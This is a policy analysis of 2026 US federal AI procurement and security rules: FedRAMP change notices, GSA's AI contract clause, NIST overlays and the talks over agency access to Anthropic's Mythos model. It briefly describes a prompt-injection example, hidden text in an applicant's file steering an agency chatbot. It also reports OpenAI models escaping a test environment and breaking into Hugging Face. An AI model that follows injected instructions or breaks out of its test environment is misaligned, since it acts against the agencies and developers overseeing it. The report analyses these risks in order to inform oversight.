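- the ability to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance

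OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the list, with approval at the Low level planned for early November 2025. It appears to have missed that date, since GSA was still expecting the first three AI services to finish in January 2026. On 27 April 2026, a little over eight months after the priority scheme began, OpenAI (2026) announced approval at the Moderate level for both ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, the interface through which other software uses its models. OpenAI credited 20x with avoiding a choice "between speed and rigor", though such praise would be expected from the first company on the list.

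### GPT-5.6 reaches the agencies

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, to the public on 9 July 2026. Federal customers got them a day later, an OpenAI spokesperson said in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. The models were added to the ChatGPT Enterprise service that FedRAMP had already approved and that can handle controlled unclassified information. The Department of Health and Human Services, which had bought the service through GSA's OneGov discount program, got the models for all its staff in late July.

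The article dates the first FedRAMP approval of a government ChatGPT to January 2025, but according to FedRAMP's own page, the Low approval was still planned in August 2025. January 2026 therefore seems more likely.

OpenAI spent eight months getting a service through FedRAMP, and the approval then covered what OpenAI added to that service. A source familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that certifications apply to "the cloud service offering" in FedRAMP's public listing. The approved service offered GPT-5.5 in April and also offered GPT-5.6 by July.

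Agencies can also get OpenAI's models from other hosts, each with its own approvals. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced FedRAMP High approval for several OpenAI models in Amazon's government cloud on 25 June. Microsoft offers GPT-5.6 in Azure Government. An agency with more sensitive data might therefore get OpenAI's models from a different host.

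### Whether a new model triggers a fresh review

Usually it does not. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes by their effect on the service, and AI appears among the examples for two of the categories:

- Adding models to an approved AI service is an "adaptive" change, provided that it does not expose federal data to new services. The provider must notify its customers within 10 business days *after* finishing.
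- Adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a different way is a "transformative" change. Examples are connecting a new outside service or training on federal data. The provider must give notice 30 business days before it starts, and again 10 business days before.

A provider needs a new assessment only if its service moves to a different certification class. For a transformative change, the provider should have an outside assessor review the plan if some security decisions need human judgment. The provider decides each change's category and keeps records of its reasoning, which FedRAMP can ask to see. FedRAMP can require advance approval of changes only under a corrective action plan or another agreement with the provider.

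If OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as an adaptive change on 10 July, it had until 24 July to tell agencies, so a security official could have learned about the model two weeks after staff began using it. Providers that already hold a certification do not have to follow these rules until January 2027, but OpenAI said in April that it would add features through the notification process.

Until 2026, providers had to ask permission to make significant changes to their services. FedRAMP called this one of the largest incentives for companies to build separate government versions. Its board voted to support notification instead, partly so that agencies could get new capabilities "without undue delay". The case for notification is strong for ordinary software, because a company that must wait for permission to improve its product may leave government customers with an older and possibly less secure version.

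The rule fits AI models less well because it sorts changes by what happens to the data. Switching to a model that is much better at breaking into networks can count as an adaptive change if the model runs on the same servers behind the same login. One example is GPT-5.6 Sol, which was among a group of OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

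After the incident, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, warned that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly should not sell to agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026). That is a sensible response to faster attacks, but it concerns the defenses of companies that models might attack, and Sol was already available to federal customers by then.

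Agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, are harder to classify. OpenAI said in April that agencies would soon be able to use Codex, its coding agent, through the approved ChatGPT service. A provider could call this another feature of an existing service, or it could decide that an agent working on an agency's code affects federal data in a new way. The notice period depends on this classification.

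### M-26-05 and "risk-based" assurance

On 23 January 2026, OMB changed its policy for software and hardware in general, not only cloud services. Its memorandum M-26-05 revoked two Biden-era policies, M-22-18 and its companion M-23-16. Those policies required agencies to get a signed statement from the producer of certain software before using it, as Inside Government Contracts (2026) describes. The producer attested on a standard CISA form that it followed secure development practices. The form was part of the response to the 2020 SolarWinds attack, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*.

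OMB never defines "risk-based" in its memorandum *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), so the meaning has to come from the memorandum's instructions. Each agency should check a provider's security using secure development principles and "a comprehensive risk assessment", and then write assurance policies that match its own risks and mission. It must still keep a complete inventory of its software and hardware. The agency head is ultimately responsible for the security of whatever runs on the network.

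The old form is now optional, and so is a contract term that lets the agency request a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components. For a cloud platform, an agency that adopts the term should ask for a list covering the software running in production.

OMB said the old policy "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" and ignored insecure hardware. The criticism is partly fair, because a company's signature on a form is weak evidence that its code is secure. But M-26-05 replaces a weak common requirement with requirements that each agency designs for itself, and an agency with too few experts may design weaker ones. The memo also contains nothing specific to AI. A list of software components would not normally show how a model behaves, and OMB does not ask agencies to find out another way.

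### What the process tests

FedRAMP and the agency examine how a provider runs its service, including where it keeps data, who can log in, how it encrypts information and what it logs. These protections matter a great deal for a chatbot because employees may paste almost anything into it. The criteria for giving AI services priority likewise cover logins, data separation and demand, but not what the model can do.

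The process gives much less information about whether someone can manipulate the model. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. For example, an applicant could send an agency a file with invisible text telling the chatbot to recommend approval. The attack could succeed even if every ordinary safeguard worked as designed, with an authorized employee opening the file, an encrypted connection and an accurate log. Limiting which files and systems the chatbot can reach would reduce the damage, but it would not show how often the model follows hidden instructions.

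NIST's existing controls help an agency restrict which accounts and files an AI agent can use. They do not measure how often the agent misunderstands its task or uses its permitted access to do something nobody requested.

FedRAMP also does not assess a model's ability to attack other computers. The government examines that elsewhere, partly through classified capability tests. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had restricted GPT-5.6 and then cleared it for a broad launch, in what Axios described as case-by-case negotiation over access. Under FedRAMP's change rules, a provider's notice of a change does not depend on the results of capability tests like these.

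### NIST's unfinished controls

NIST has been working on part of this gap since August 2025, when it published a concept paper on "overlays" for AI. An overlay adapts the general catalogue to one kind of technology by selecting controls, changing them and adding guidance. NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* argues that methods similar to those for any software can manage the risks to AI, since an AI system depends heavily on the infrastructure beneath it. This is a reasonable starting point, and it would let agencies build on procedures they already have.

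NIST has made slow progress on the overlays. It released an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026. In May it expected a draft that summer, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). But NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October, lists only the concept paper and the outline. In the October update, NIST renamed the project to follow the president's order that agencies call AI "super intelligence".

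Predictive AI means systems that score or classify things, such as résumés or credit applications. The overlay for these systems is the furthest along, and agencies still have no draft overlay for chatbots or agents.

Even once finished, the overlays may leave out a good deal. NIST says they focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, which would cover theft of a model's weights and probably some manipulation. The developer overlay could go further, because NIST wants to connect it to its draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI, is also incomplete. NIST had planned an initial public draft for 2026, but in November it still listed the profile's status as "Reviewing Comments".

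### The CISO Council's working group

Agency chief information security officers (CISOs), who run security under the agency CIOs, have their own council. On 14 October 2026 Michael Duffy, the acting federal CISO at OMB, said that the council had set up a working group on AI security governance. He told a conference audience that included MeriTalk reporters that the group would think about how officials will make decisions with AI in future and make sure that agencies have a framework to govern AI systems. ExecutiveGov's *Acting Federal CISO Michael Duffy Sets 4 Cyber Priorities* (2026) adds that the group is to develop repeatable approaches to managing systems, human oversight and decisions about risk.

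The group could be useful because the officials who advise on authorizations would share information with each other. But neither account mentions a deadline or a test that a model would have to pass. Much of the group's work also seems to concern using AI for security rather than securing AI.

### Too slow, or looking at the wrong things

Jesse Lambert, a consultant on AI adoption, argues in FedScoop's *The White House wants quicker AI adoption. Can agencies make it happen?* that approval is too slow. Lambert writes that tools can spend months in evaluation and are often behind the commercial market by the time employees get them. Some agencies avoid the delay by building their own chatbots, many of which run on older models. Lambert also reads M-26-05, a memorandum about software and hardware security, too broadly as a call for faster technology adoption.

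Officials responsible for security worry instead about gaps in existing policies. Duffy said in February 2026 that these policies were largely responses to past cyber incidents and did not account for the risks of AI, according to FedScoop's *White House looks to pilot AI, ‘empower CISOs’*. Cheri Benedict, a supply chain adviser in the federal CIO's office, was asked in August how the government was dealing with supply chain threats from autonomous agents, and replied that it was "still figuring that out", according to FedScoop's *‘Ruthless prioritization’ needed in face of AI threats, says White House official*.

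Nick Marinos, who leads GAO's cybersecurity work, warned in November that agencies may struggle to secure their networks if they deploy AI without documentation or a way to see how it works. But ExecutiveGov reported that Marinos also expects AI mainly to worsen existing security problems rather than create new ones, and that Marinos suggested Congress revisit FISMA in 2027. If that expectation is right, faster patching and better access controls would address much of the danger, and FedRAMP's recent changes help more than they appear to.

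Both complaints can be true because they mostly concern different stages. The long wait occurs when a new service seeks certification or an agency conducts its own review. The weakness on AI risk arises later, when a provider adds a more capable model and reports it afterward. FedRAMP already requires each change notice to include a business or security impact analysis. It could require that analysis to include capability and manipulation test results for the most capable models, and it could ask for the notice before launch without making providers wait for permission.

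## How the rules become terms in contracts with developers

FedRAMP lets a provider start using a new model in an approved service and tell agencies afterward. An agency that wants more control has to write it into the contract.

The ban on training commercial AI with agency data shows how a policy gets from OMB to a developer:

1. OMB memorandum: in April 2025, M-25-22 told agencies to put the ban in their AI contracts.
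2. Agency policy: GSA wrote a standard clause that includes the ban.
3. Solicitation: a contracting officer attaches the clause to the invitation to bid.
4. Contract: the winning company signs, and passes the ban on to subcontractors that handle the data.
5. Remedy: if the company breaks the ban, the agency can suspend use of the model or end the contract.

The second step took longest. M-25-22 applied to solicitations from 30 September 2025, but GSA's clause did not become mandatory until 19 October 2026. In the meantime, contracting officers presumably had to come up with their own wording.

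In *1st AI Acquisition Regulation Raises Contractor Concerns*, Ramish and Colson (2026) call GSA's text the first acquisition regulation clause specifically about AI. It covers contracts that GSA runs, including those that other agencies order from. An agency that buys through its own contract can use different terms.

### Three versions in seven months

GSA published the first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026 as part of a routine update to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. Companies had two weeks to comment. After they asked for more time, GSA extended the deadline to 3 April and removed the clause from the update, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). In its *Significant Changes Attachment for MAS Refresh 31* (2026), GSA promised to consider comments but not to answer them formally.

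A second draft followed on 17 June, with a listening session on 14 July and comments due by 3 August. GSA issued the current text on 28 September. It is a class deviation, an approved departure from the procurement regulations for a whole category of contracts, not a final rule as some law firms call it. GSA can use it before making a formal rule.

| Term | March draft | June draft | In force since October |
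|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for AI capabilities | Large language models (LLMs) that process government data, with exceptions | Purchases where an LLM is a "material feature" and government data goes into or comes out of it |
| Government data | Government owns it; no training on it | Same, with a ban on transfers to unauthorized parties | Same ownership and training ban, with a narrower definition of the data |
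| Permitted uses | Any lawful purpose; no refusals under the supplier's own policies | GSA pulls back the license and drops the no-refusal rule | No reported return to the March terms |
| American AI | Foreign systems and components banned | US companies preferred; control by adversary governments banned | US systems preferred, with protection against foreign control |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, for any confirmed or suspected incident | 72 hours, including incidents at third parties | 72 hours, if the incident may affect government data |
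| Disclosure | Every AI system used, and changes made to satisfy outside rules | Trade secrets exempt from documentation duties | Changes made for foreign governments or their rules |
| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every company behind the AI | Four supplier roles, each with its own clause | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |

### Data and permitted uses

Under the March draft, supplier staff could look at government data only when strictly necessary, and had to record each time in a log the government could see. When the contract ended, the supplier had to delete all the data and certify in writing that it had done so. Companies seem to have objected less to these data-handling rules than to GSA's claims of ownership.

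In March, GSA claimed ownership of every "custom development", including configurations made for the government. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026) warned that connecting a commercial model to a government data source might create something the government owned and the company could not reuse. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the current clause lets contractors keep their existing software, models and know-how, even if they improve them during the contract. Contractors also keep "general capability gains" that reveal no government data.

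Records about how agencies use a model were harder to classify. GSA no longer counts metadata and logs as model outputs, but it now defines "government usage context" as information that exists because the government used AI and that reveals how the government works or supports a material inference about its nonpublic activities. A record showing that a trade agency had suddenly started asking about one country's steel industry might qualify, even if it didn't include the questions. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test at the July session, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

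The March draft was much more aggressive about permitted uses. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required the contractor to license the system for "any lawful Government purpose". The system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The draft appeared soon after the government's break with Anthropic over permitted uses, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes.

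This term was risky for security because developers rely largely on their own policies to stop their models from writing malware or helping with weapons. GSA did not ask for retraining, so refusals learned in training could have stayed, but a filter the developer runs on top of the model would have been harder to defend. A government cyber team may have good reasons to want such filters off, but the term would have applied equally to an office that uses a chatbot to write press releases.

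GSA removed the no-refusal rule in June, as Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports. The clause still overrides a supplier's commercial terms where they conflict. But a developer's usage policy probably still applies, because the clause no longer seems to give agencies a general right that the policy could contradict. An agency can still ask for that right in its own negotiations.

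### Foreign and open models

Read literally, the March ban on components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities" could have disqualified a product for using one foreign-made software library. In June GSA narrowed the ban to models and core components from organizations under the direction, influence or control of an adversary government. According to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026), the change allowed incidental foreign components and globally operated infrastructure if they brought no prohibited foreign control.

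Under the current clause, contractors must maximize their use of systems that are American in development, management and operation, and that are protected against foreign control or compelled disclosure of data. GSA distinguishes fully open models, whose makers publish the architecture, weights, code and data, from open-weight models, whose makers publish only the weights. A prime contractor does not have to pass the foreign-control terms down for a fully open model, but this exception does not cover open-weight models.

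This partly settles how to treat a Chinese open-weight model that runs on servers in Virginia, a question OMB left open in M-25-22. Developers of such models usually keep their training data private, so the exception would not apply and the contractor would be subject to the foreign-control terms. GSA's distinction is reasonable up to a point, because outsiders with the data and code can look for tampering. But nobody can read an entire training set, and a fully open model from a hostile country could still contain a deliberately planted flaw.

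### Incidents, disclosures and new versions

The June draft could have required a contractor to report an incident at a supplier even if the incident did not affect government data. Contractors now have to report an incident only if it both affects a model used under the contract and could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. A report the contractor already files under FedRAMP or CISA rules counts if it contains substantially the same information and the contracting officer gets it at the same time. Contractors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning about it, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

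These triggers cover stolen data better than stolen models. If someone copied a developer's weights without touching any agency's data, the developer might not have to report it under the clause. The same is probably true if a model breaks out of a developer's test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Other agreements could require notice, but a contracting officer could not rely on this clause to require it.

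The disclosure terms also became narrower. In March, GSA wanted to know whether a supplier had modified its AI to comply with any "non-U.S. federal government or commercial" framework, which could cover a California statute as well as European law. The contractor must now disclose, after due diligence, changes made at a foreign government's request or to comply with foreign requirements. A developer that adjusted its model for the European Union would presumably still have to tell GSA.

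For agents and other systems that work in several steps, the contractor must provide a summary of the recorded steps. The summary should help an agency find out, for example, which files an agent opened, if the system recorded that. GSA does not ask for an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

The terms on new versions matter most for frontier models. In March, GSA proposed that contractors make a reasonable effort to let agencies try a new major version for 30 days, or a minor version for 15 days, before the old one became unavailable. By June, GSA had changed the heading from "change management" to "change notification". The current clause gives the contractor seven calendar days to report a material change that makes outputs more biased, weakens safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, or makes the model less accurate or capable.

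This rule on guardrails adds to FedRAMP, which has no comparable rule. However, it would not require notice if a model became much better at breaking into networks while its guardrails stayed the same. The agency would then have to rely on FedRAMP's notice alone.

### Who answers for the developer

Many agencies buy AI from a reseller or from an integrator, which builds another company's model into its own product. The March draft made that seller responsible for any company that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses" the AI, even if the two had no contract. In June, GSA divided suppliers into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, each with its own companion clause. The prime contractor also had to get each supplier to attest that it had implemented the requirements.

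Industry groups argued that this still put duties on the wrong companies. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) criticized the clause's vague scope and the duties that only a model's owner could fulfill. BSA, which represents software companies, wanted GSA to limit the clause to LLM developers. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews suggested a different principle: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

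GSA largely adopted Nvidia's approach. A contractor now passes terms down only to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor AI, and only to the extent that they handle government data. The contractor must use "best efforts" to vet these subcontractors. The text still includes the four roles from June without defining them, which will probably cause some disputes.

The prime contractor remains responsible for the result. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that an integrator may depend on the model's provider to learn about security incidents, system changes and foreign modifications, and advises contractors to write these reporting duties into their supplier agreements. This is sound advice for a large defense contractor, but a leading AI developer may offer a small reseller only its standard agreement.

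### What GSA refused

GSA made most of its concessions on scope, ownership and paperwork, and fewer on its control over the product. It did not withdraw the rule, as Palantir wanted it to, or limit the rule to developers, as BSA requested. BSA also asked for a broader exception for commercial products. GSA exempted products in which the LLM is incidental and tools that a contractor uses only internally, but it expressly included AI-enabled document and productivity tools.

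Suppliers also failed to get their commercial terms to take precedence over GSA's, and the government gained a stronger right to suspend a model. Under the June draft, a suspension could last until the supplier had fixed the performance problem. Under the current wording, the government "retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time". In return, GSA set a cap of 25% of the affected order on what a contractor might owe for decommissioning after a termination for cause.

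The rules on political bias changed most between drafts. The March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the administration's unbiased AI principles. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA made these terms stricter in June. After civil liberties groups and companies objected, GSA replaced most of these terms with a duty to use "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity.

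Tillipman welcomed the new wording, telling FedScoop's K. Sophie Will, "Hallelujah." But GSA could not drop the subject entirely because the president's 2025 order still applies. Contractors must still supply documents about the principles on request, and the government can test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the new wording to pressure a vendor, though with less discretion than before.

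### Getting the clause into existing contracts

GSA's senior procurement executive can approve a class deviation without a vote in Congress or a formal rulemaking. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), a January memo that began GSA's rewrite of its procurement rules, describes the procedure. Contracting officers may use a deviation immediately and must use it from its effective date. It lasts until GSA rescinds it or makes it a regulation. GSA writes the text, but OMB influences the process through M-25-22 and a separate memorandum on simplifying procurement rules.

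New solicitations get the clause automatically. A contracting officer can add it to an existing contract only "with appropriate consideration", which in contract law means the company gets something of value in return. For companies already on the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA plans to add the clause through mass modifications, which send the same amendment to every contract holder.

A company can decline such an amendment, but doing so is risky because GSA can then refuse to extend its contract, according to an April article in National Law Review. The article said contractors would have 60 days to accept and predicted that the amendment would come with the next Schedule update. Instead, GSA spent the summer rewriting the clause.

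### The Pentagon's templates

The Defense Department has its own contract language for M-26-04, OMB's memorandum on bias in language models. On 20 October 2026, the day after GSA's clause became mandatory, the department's procurement policy chief, John Tenaglia, sent three templates to the military services and defense agencies. Compliance with the White House policy is mandatory, but buyers can adapt the templates' wording to the purchase and its risks (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

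The first template is a memo in which the office that needs the AI chooses which transparency requirements to apply. The second is solicitation language that tells bidders which documents to submit. The third puts the requirements into the contract's statement of work. According to Tenaglia's attachments, resellers usually have less information to give than developers.

GSA and the Pentagon are carrying out the same presidential order, but the Pentagon built its templates around the unbiased AI principles three weeks after GSA had removed most of that language from its own clause. A developer that sells one chatbot through GSA and also directly to the Army may have to promise GSA "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and document the chatbot's political neutrality for the Army.

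As Harper describes them, none of the three templates sets security requirements. They would not satisfy the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act's separate provisions on securing purchased AI.

### OneGov and the government's bargaining power

GSA also negotiates prices with developers through a program called OneGov, which makes government-wide agreements with large technology companies so that agencies do not each have to negotiate their own. In the first AI offers, made in August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each charged a nominal $1 for a year. FedScoop reported in the summer of 2026 that millions of federal employees had been using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under OneGov deals that were to expire the following month.

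GSA had a strong position at the start because several developers wanted federal customers at the same time, and each could see its rivals offering almost free access. The government's position is weaker when such a deal ends. By then, employees have learned one product and connected their files to it. An agency that has told its whole staff to use a chatbot can't easily take it away if the new price is too high or the supplier objects to a security term.

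Very low prices also weaken contract remedies. Withholding payment has little effect when the payment is a dollar. GSA's cap on decommissioning costs is 25% of the affected order, so on a $1 order it would be 25 cents. The early deals predate the clause, but the problem would arise with any new promotional offer. GSA could avoid it by setting a minimum amount for the cap.

The renewals gave GSA an opportunity because they came just as the clause was ready. A company that wants to keep millions of users has a reason to accept terms it might have rejected in a small contract. GSA would do best with at least two suppliers that agencies could realistically switch between. The clause's data portability terms help with switching, although agencies would also have to retrain staff, which is harder than moving files.

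Dependence on a few suppliers is a bigger problem for security terms than for price. If one developer charges too much, an agency can buy a slightly worse model from another. But if all the leading developers reject the same term, such as early access to test results, the agency must drop the term or use a weaker model. A developer with large commercial sales may also lose less by giving up a federal contract than by delaying a product for all its customers.

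### Procurement as a form of regulation

Crowell & Moring called M-26-04 the federal government's most significant regulation of AI so far, reasoning that the government is the world's largest buyer and its demands can change how companies build products. GSA's clause is a useful test of that idea because its duties are much more detailed.

Procurement rules can change quickly. Less than four weeks after President Trump took office in January 2025, GSA used class deviations to remove decades-old equal opportunity clauses from new contracts, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues FAR Class Deviations Implementing DEI Requirements* (2025). The government had earlier used the same method to impose COVID-19 vaccination requirements on contractors. The AI clause became mandatory more than seven months after its first draft and about a year and a half after OMB's memorandum. It probably took longer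 partly because deleting a clause gives suppliers no new duties, while GSA's first AI draft contained duties that many suppliers could not have met.

The clause is narrower than Crowell & Moring's argument suggests. It doesn't apply to a company that sells nothing to the government, or to a contractor that uses AI only in its back office. A developer can also build a separate government version and leave its commercial product unchanged. FedRAMP's recent changes reduce the incentive to do that, so a feature such as the record of an agent's steps might well spread to other customers. A promise not to train on government data doesn't spread this way, because the developer can make it to one customer without extending it to others.

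GSA can change the rules without Congress, which creates problems for both developers and civil liberties groups. It published three different standards for political bias in under seven months, and it can rescind the current one by memo. Developers may hesitate to redesign a product around a term that could disappear, and the data protections that civil liberties groups welcomed could disappear the same way. GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with public comment, which would make the terms harder to reverse, but has not set a date.

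Still, the same flexibility would let GSA deal with dangerous capabilities fairly quickly. It could use another class deviation to add a duty to report a large increase in a model's hacking ability. It may not need new wording to start testing, since the clause already lets the government run automated assessments for "safety" and "other factors determined by the Government". Agencies' shortage of technical experts would probably be the bigger obstacle.

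## The 2026 talks over agency access to Anthropic's Mythos model

Contract clauses help an agency only when the developer is willing to sell. In April 2026, Anthropic was not offering its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Agencies that wanted it had to wait while the White House and the company discussed terms. These talks are the clearest example of federal officials working out rules for a single model. The evidence is uneven, consisting of one leaked email, a few on-the-record statements, and many anonymous claims to reporters.

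### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but its coding ability made it unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found thousands of serious flaws that the software's own developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Developers had already fixed the three that Anthropic described:

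- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, sat in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing it.
- Several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software on most of the world's servers, let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine once the model had chained them together.

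Mythos Preview wrote many exploits without human help. Defenders who learn about a flaw can fix it, but attackers can use a working exploit immediately. Anthropic therefore decided against a general release. It first wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them on a less risky Claude Opus model.

In the meantime, Anthropic gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing. It let eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, use the model to search their own systems for weaknesses. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software could do the same. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity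 or critical flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Anthropic's public list of launch partners for Mythos included no federal agency, although the company had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department, as Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell urged Wall Street leaders to use the model on their own systems, even though the Treasury was still trying to get access.

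### The federal CIO's email

On 14 April Greg Barbaccia, then the federal CIO, emailed technology and cybersecurity chiefs at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice and State, and at several other agencies. The subject line was "Mythos Model Access". Bloomberg obtained the email, and the Miami Herald ran Bloomberg's story as *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*.

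Barbaccia wrote that the administration was working with model providers, other industry partners and the intelligence community to put "appropriate guardrails and safeguards" in place before "potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". Recipients could expect to hear more "in the coming weeks". Barbaccia did not promise access, give a date or explain how agencies might use the model.

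Bloomberg said OMB was setting up protections so that agencies could begin using Mythos, but OMB's email was more tentative. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* adds that OMB sent the email because agencies had been asking whether they could use the model, so it may have been closer to a holding reply than an announcement.

OMB further played down its examination of Mythos on 17 April. According to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’*, a spokesperson said that there were "no policy changes" and "no OMB policy process happening on this issue", and that OMB was "not giving access to anything to agencies".

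The email and the denial are compatible if "policy process" means drafting a memorandum that binds agencies, since OMB could discuss safeguards with a company without drafting one. But the denial made it harder to tell who was responsible for the guardrails. If OMB was designing them, it was doing so informally, and agencies had no document setting out the rules. If another office was designing them, agencies could not rely on the federal CIO's email to know whom to ask.

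### Talks at the White House

Also on 17 April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. They discussed the use of Mythos in government and the company's security practices, Axios reported. Both sides called the meeting productive. Unnamed sources expected the next steps to involve departments other than the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over permitted uses.

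Administration officials who spoke anonymously disagreed about Anthropic. One told Axios that the company was making progress with the White House but not with the Pentagon. This official argued that the Pentagon dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons hardly mattered to a department such as Energy, which worries about Chinese attacks on the power grid. Another official accepted that the government should evaluate every leading model but accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to win friends in Washington.

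The first argument is persuasive for civilian agencies. A department that wants to find security flaws in its own software doesn't need permission to build autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's restrictions would hardly affect its work. The Pentagon's objection was broader, because some defense officials doubted that the military could rely on Anthropic when it needed the company.

Some parts of the government already had the model. Two sources told Axios in April that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview, and one said the model was being used more widely in the department. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, which relied on a Bloomberg report, said the agency was impressed by how quickly the model found vulnerabilities. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, was reportedly evaluating it too.

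Two other sources told Axios that CISA, which helps civilian agencies defend their networks, did not have access to Mythos on 21 April. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce by then, but Axios could not establish whether the turmoil had delayed CISA's efforts to get the model.

### Barbaccia's remarks of 28 April

Two weeks after the email, Barbaccia told a reporter that no federal agency had deployed Mythos and that ONCD was coordinating the government's approach. His exposure to the model had been limited to evaluations and benchmark tests, according to CyberScoop's *Federal CIO cautious on Anthropic’s Mythos despite planned rollout* (2026).

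The claim about deployment conflicts with the reports about the NSA. Barbaccia, the federal CIO, may have meant only civilian agencies, because OMB's policies do not cover the systems where the NSA does most of its work. He may also have counted the NSA's use as testing, or he may not have known what the agency was doing with the model.

Barbaccia also doubted that the test results would carry over to real networks. He thought the model would make a novice attacker more efficient, but said "the jury is still out" on how it would perform against human defenders with working alarms. He noted that attackers can exploit some flaws only for a few nanoseconds while a computer starts up, so agencies should first work out which systems are most worth protecting.

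These were sensible questions in April, but they applied more to attack than to defense. An agency scanning its own code doesn't have to get past any defenses. It only needs the model to find flaws that matter, and it can check the results itself.

### What "modified" and "guardrails" might have meant

Barbaccia's email defined neither word, and Anthropic declined to comment on the plan. The closest thing to an official explanation came from an unnamed official in The Indian Express' *White House to give US agencies Anthropic Mythos access*, who said that any new technology needs a period of technical evaluation for fidelity and security. That explains a delay, but not what the government wanted to change.

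One possibility is a version with filters that block dangerous requests, and the other is an unchanged model with stricter controls on who can use it, which systems they can scan and where the results go. Anthropic later built something like the filtered version. Anthropic (2026) describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which followed Mythos Preview, as two configurations of the same new model. Fable 5 was the public one and had added cybersecurity safeguards.

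If an agency scans the software that pays out benefits and the model flags a suspicious line of code, staff need to know whether an attacker could use it. The quickest way to find out is often to have the model write an exploit and run it on a test copy of the system. A filter that blocks exploits would prevent this, so staff would have to do the hardest part themselves. Controls on users and systems would not reduce the model's capabilities, but the agency would have to trust the people with logins.

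Classifiers are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic now offers "reduced blocking classifiers" to security professionals who qualify, so it seems to accept that these filters can obstruct legitimate work.

The April reports also did not say who would test the modified version, who would approve each agency's access, or whether Anthropic could see the flaws its model found. The last question may be the most sensitive, because a list of unpatched flaws in government systems would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service. A guardrail that kept this list off Anthropic's servers might matter more than a filter on the model.

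### ONCD and the agency CIOs

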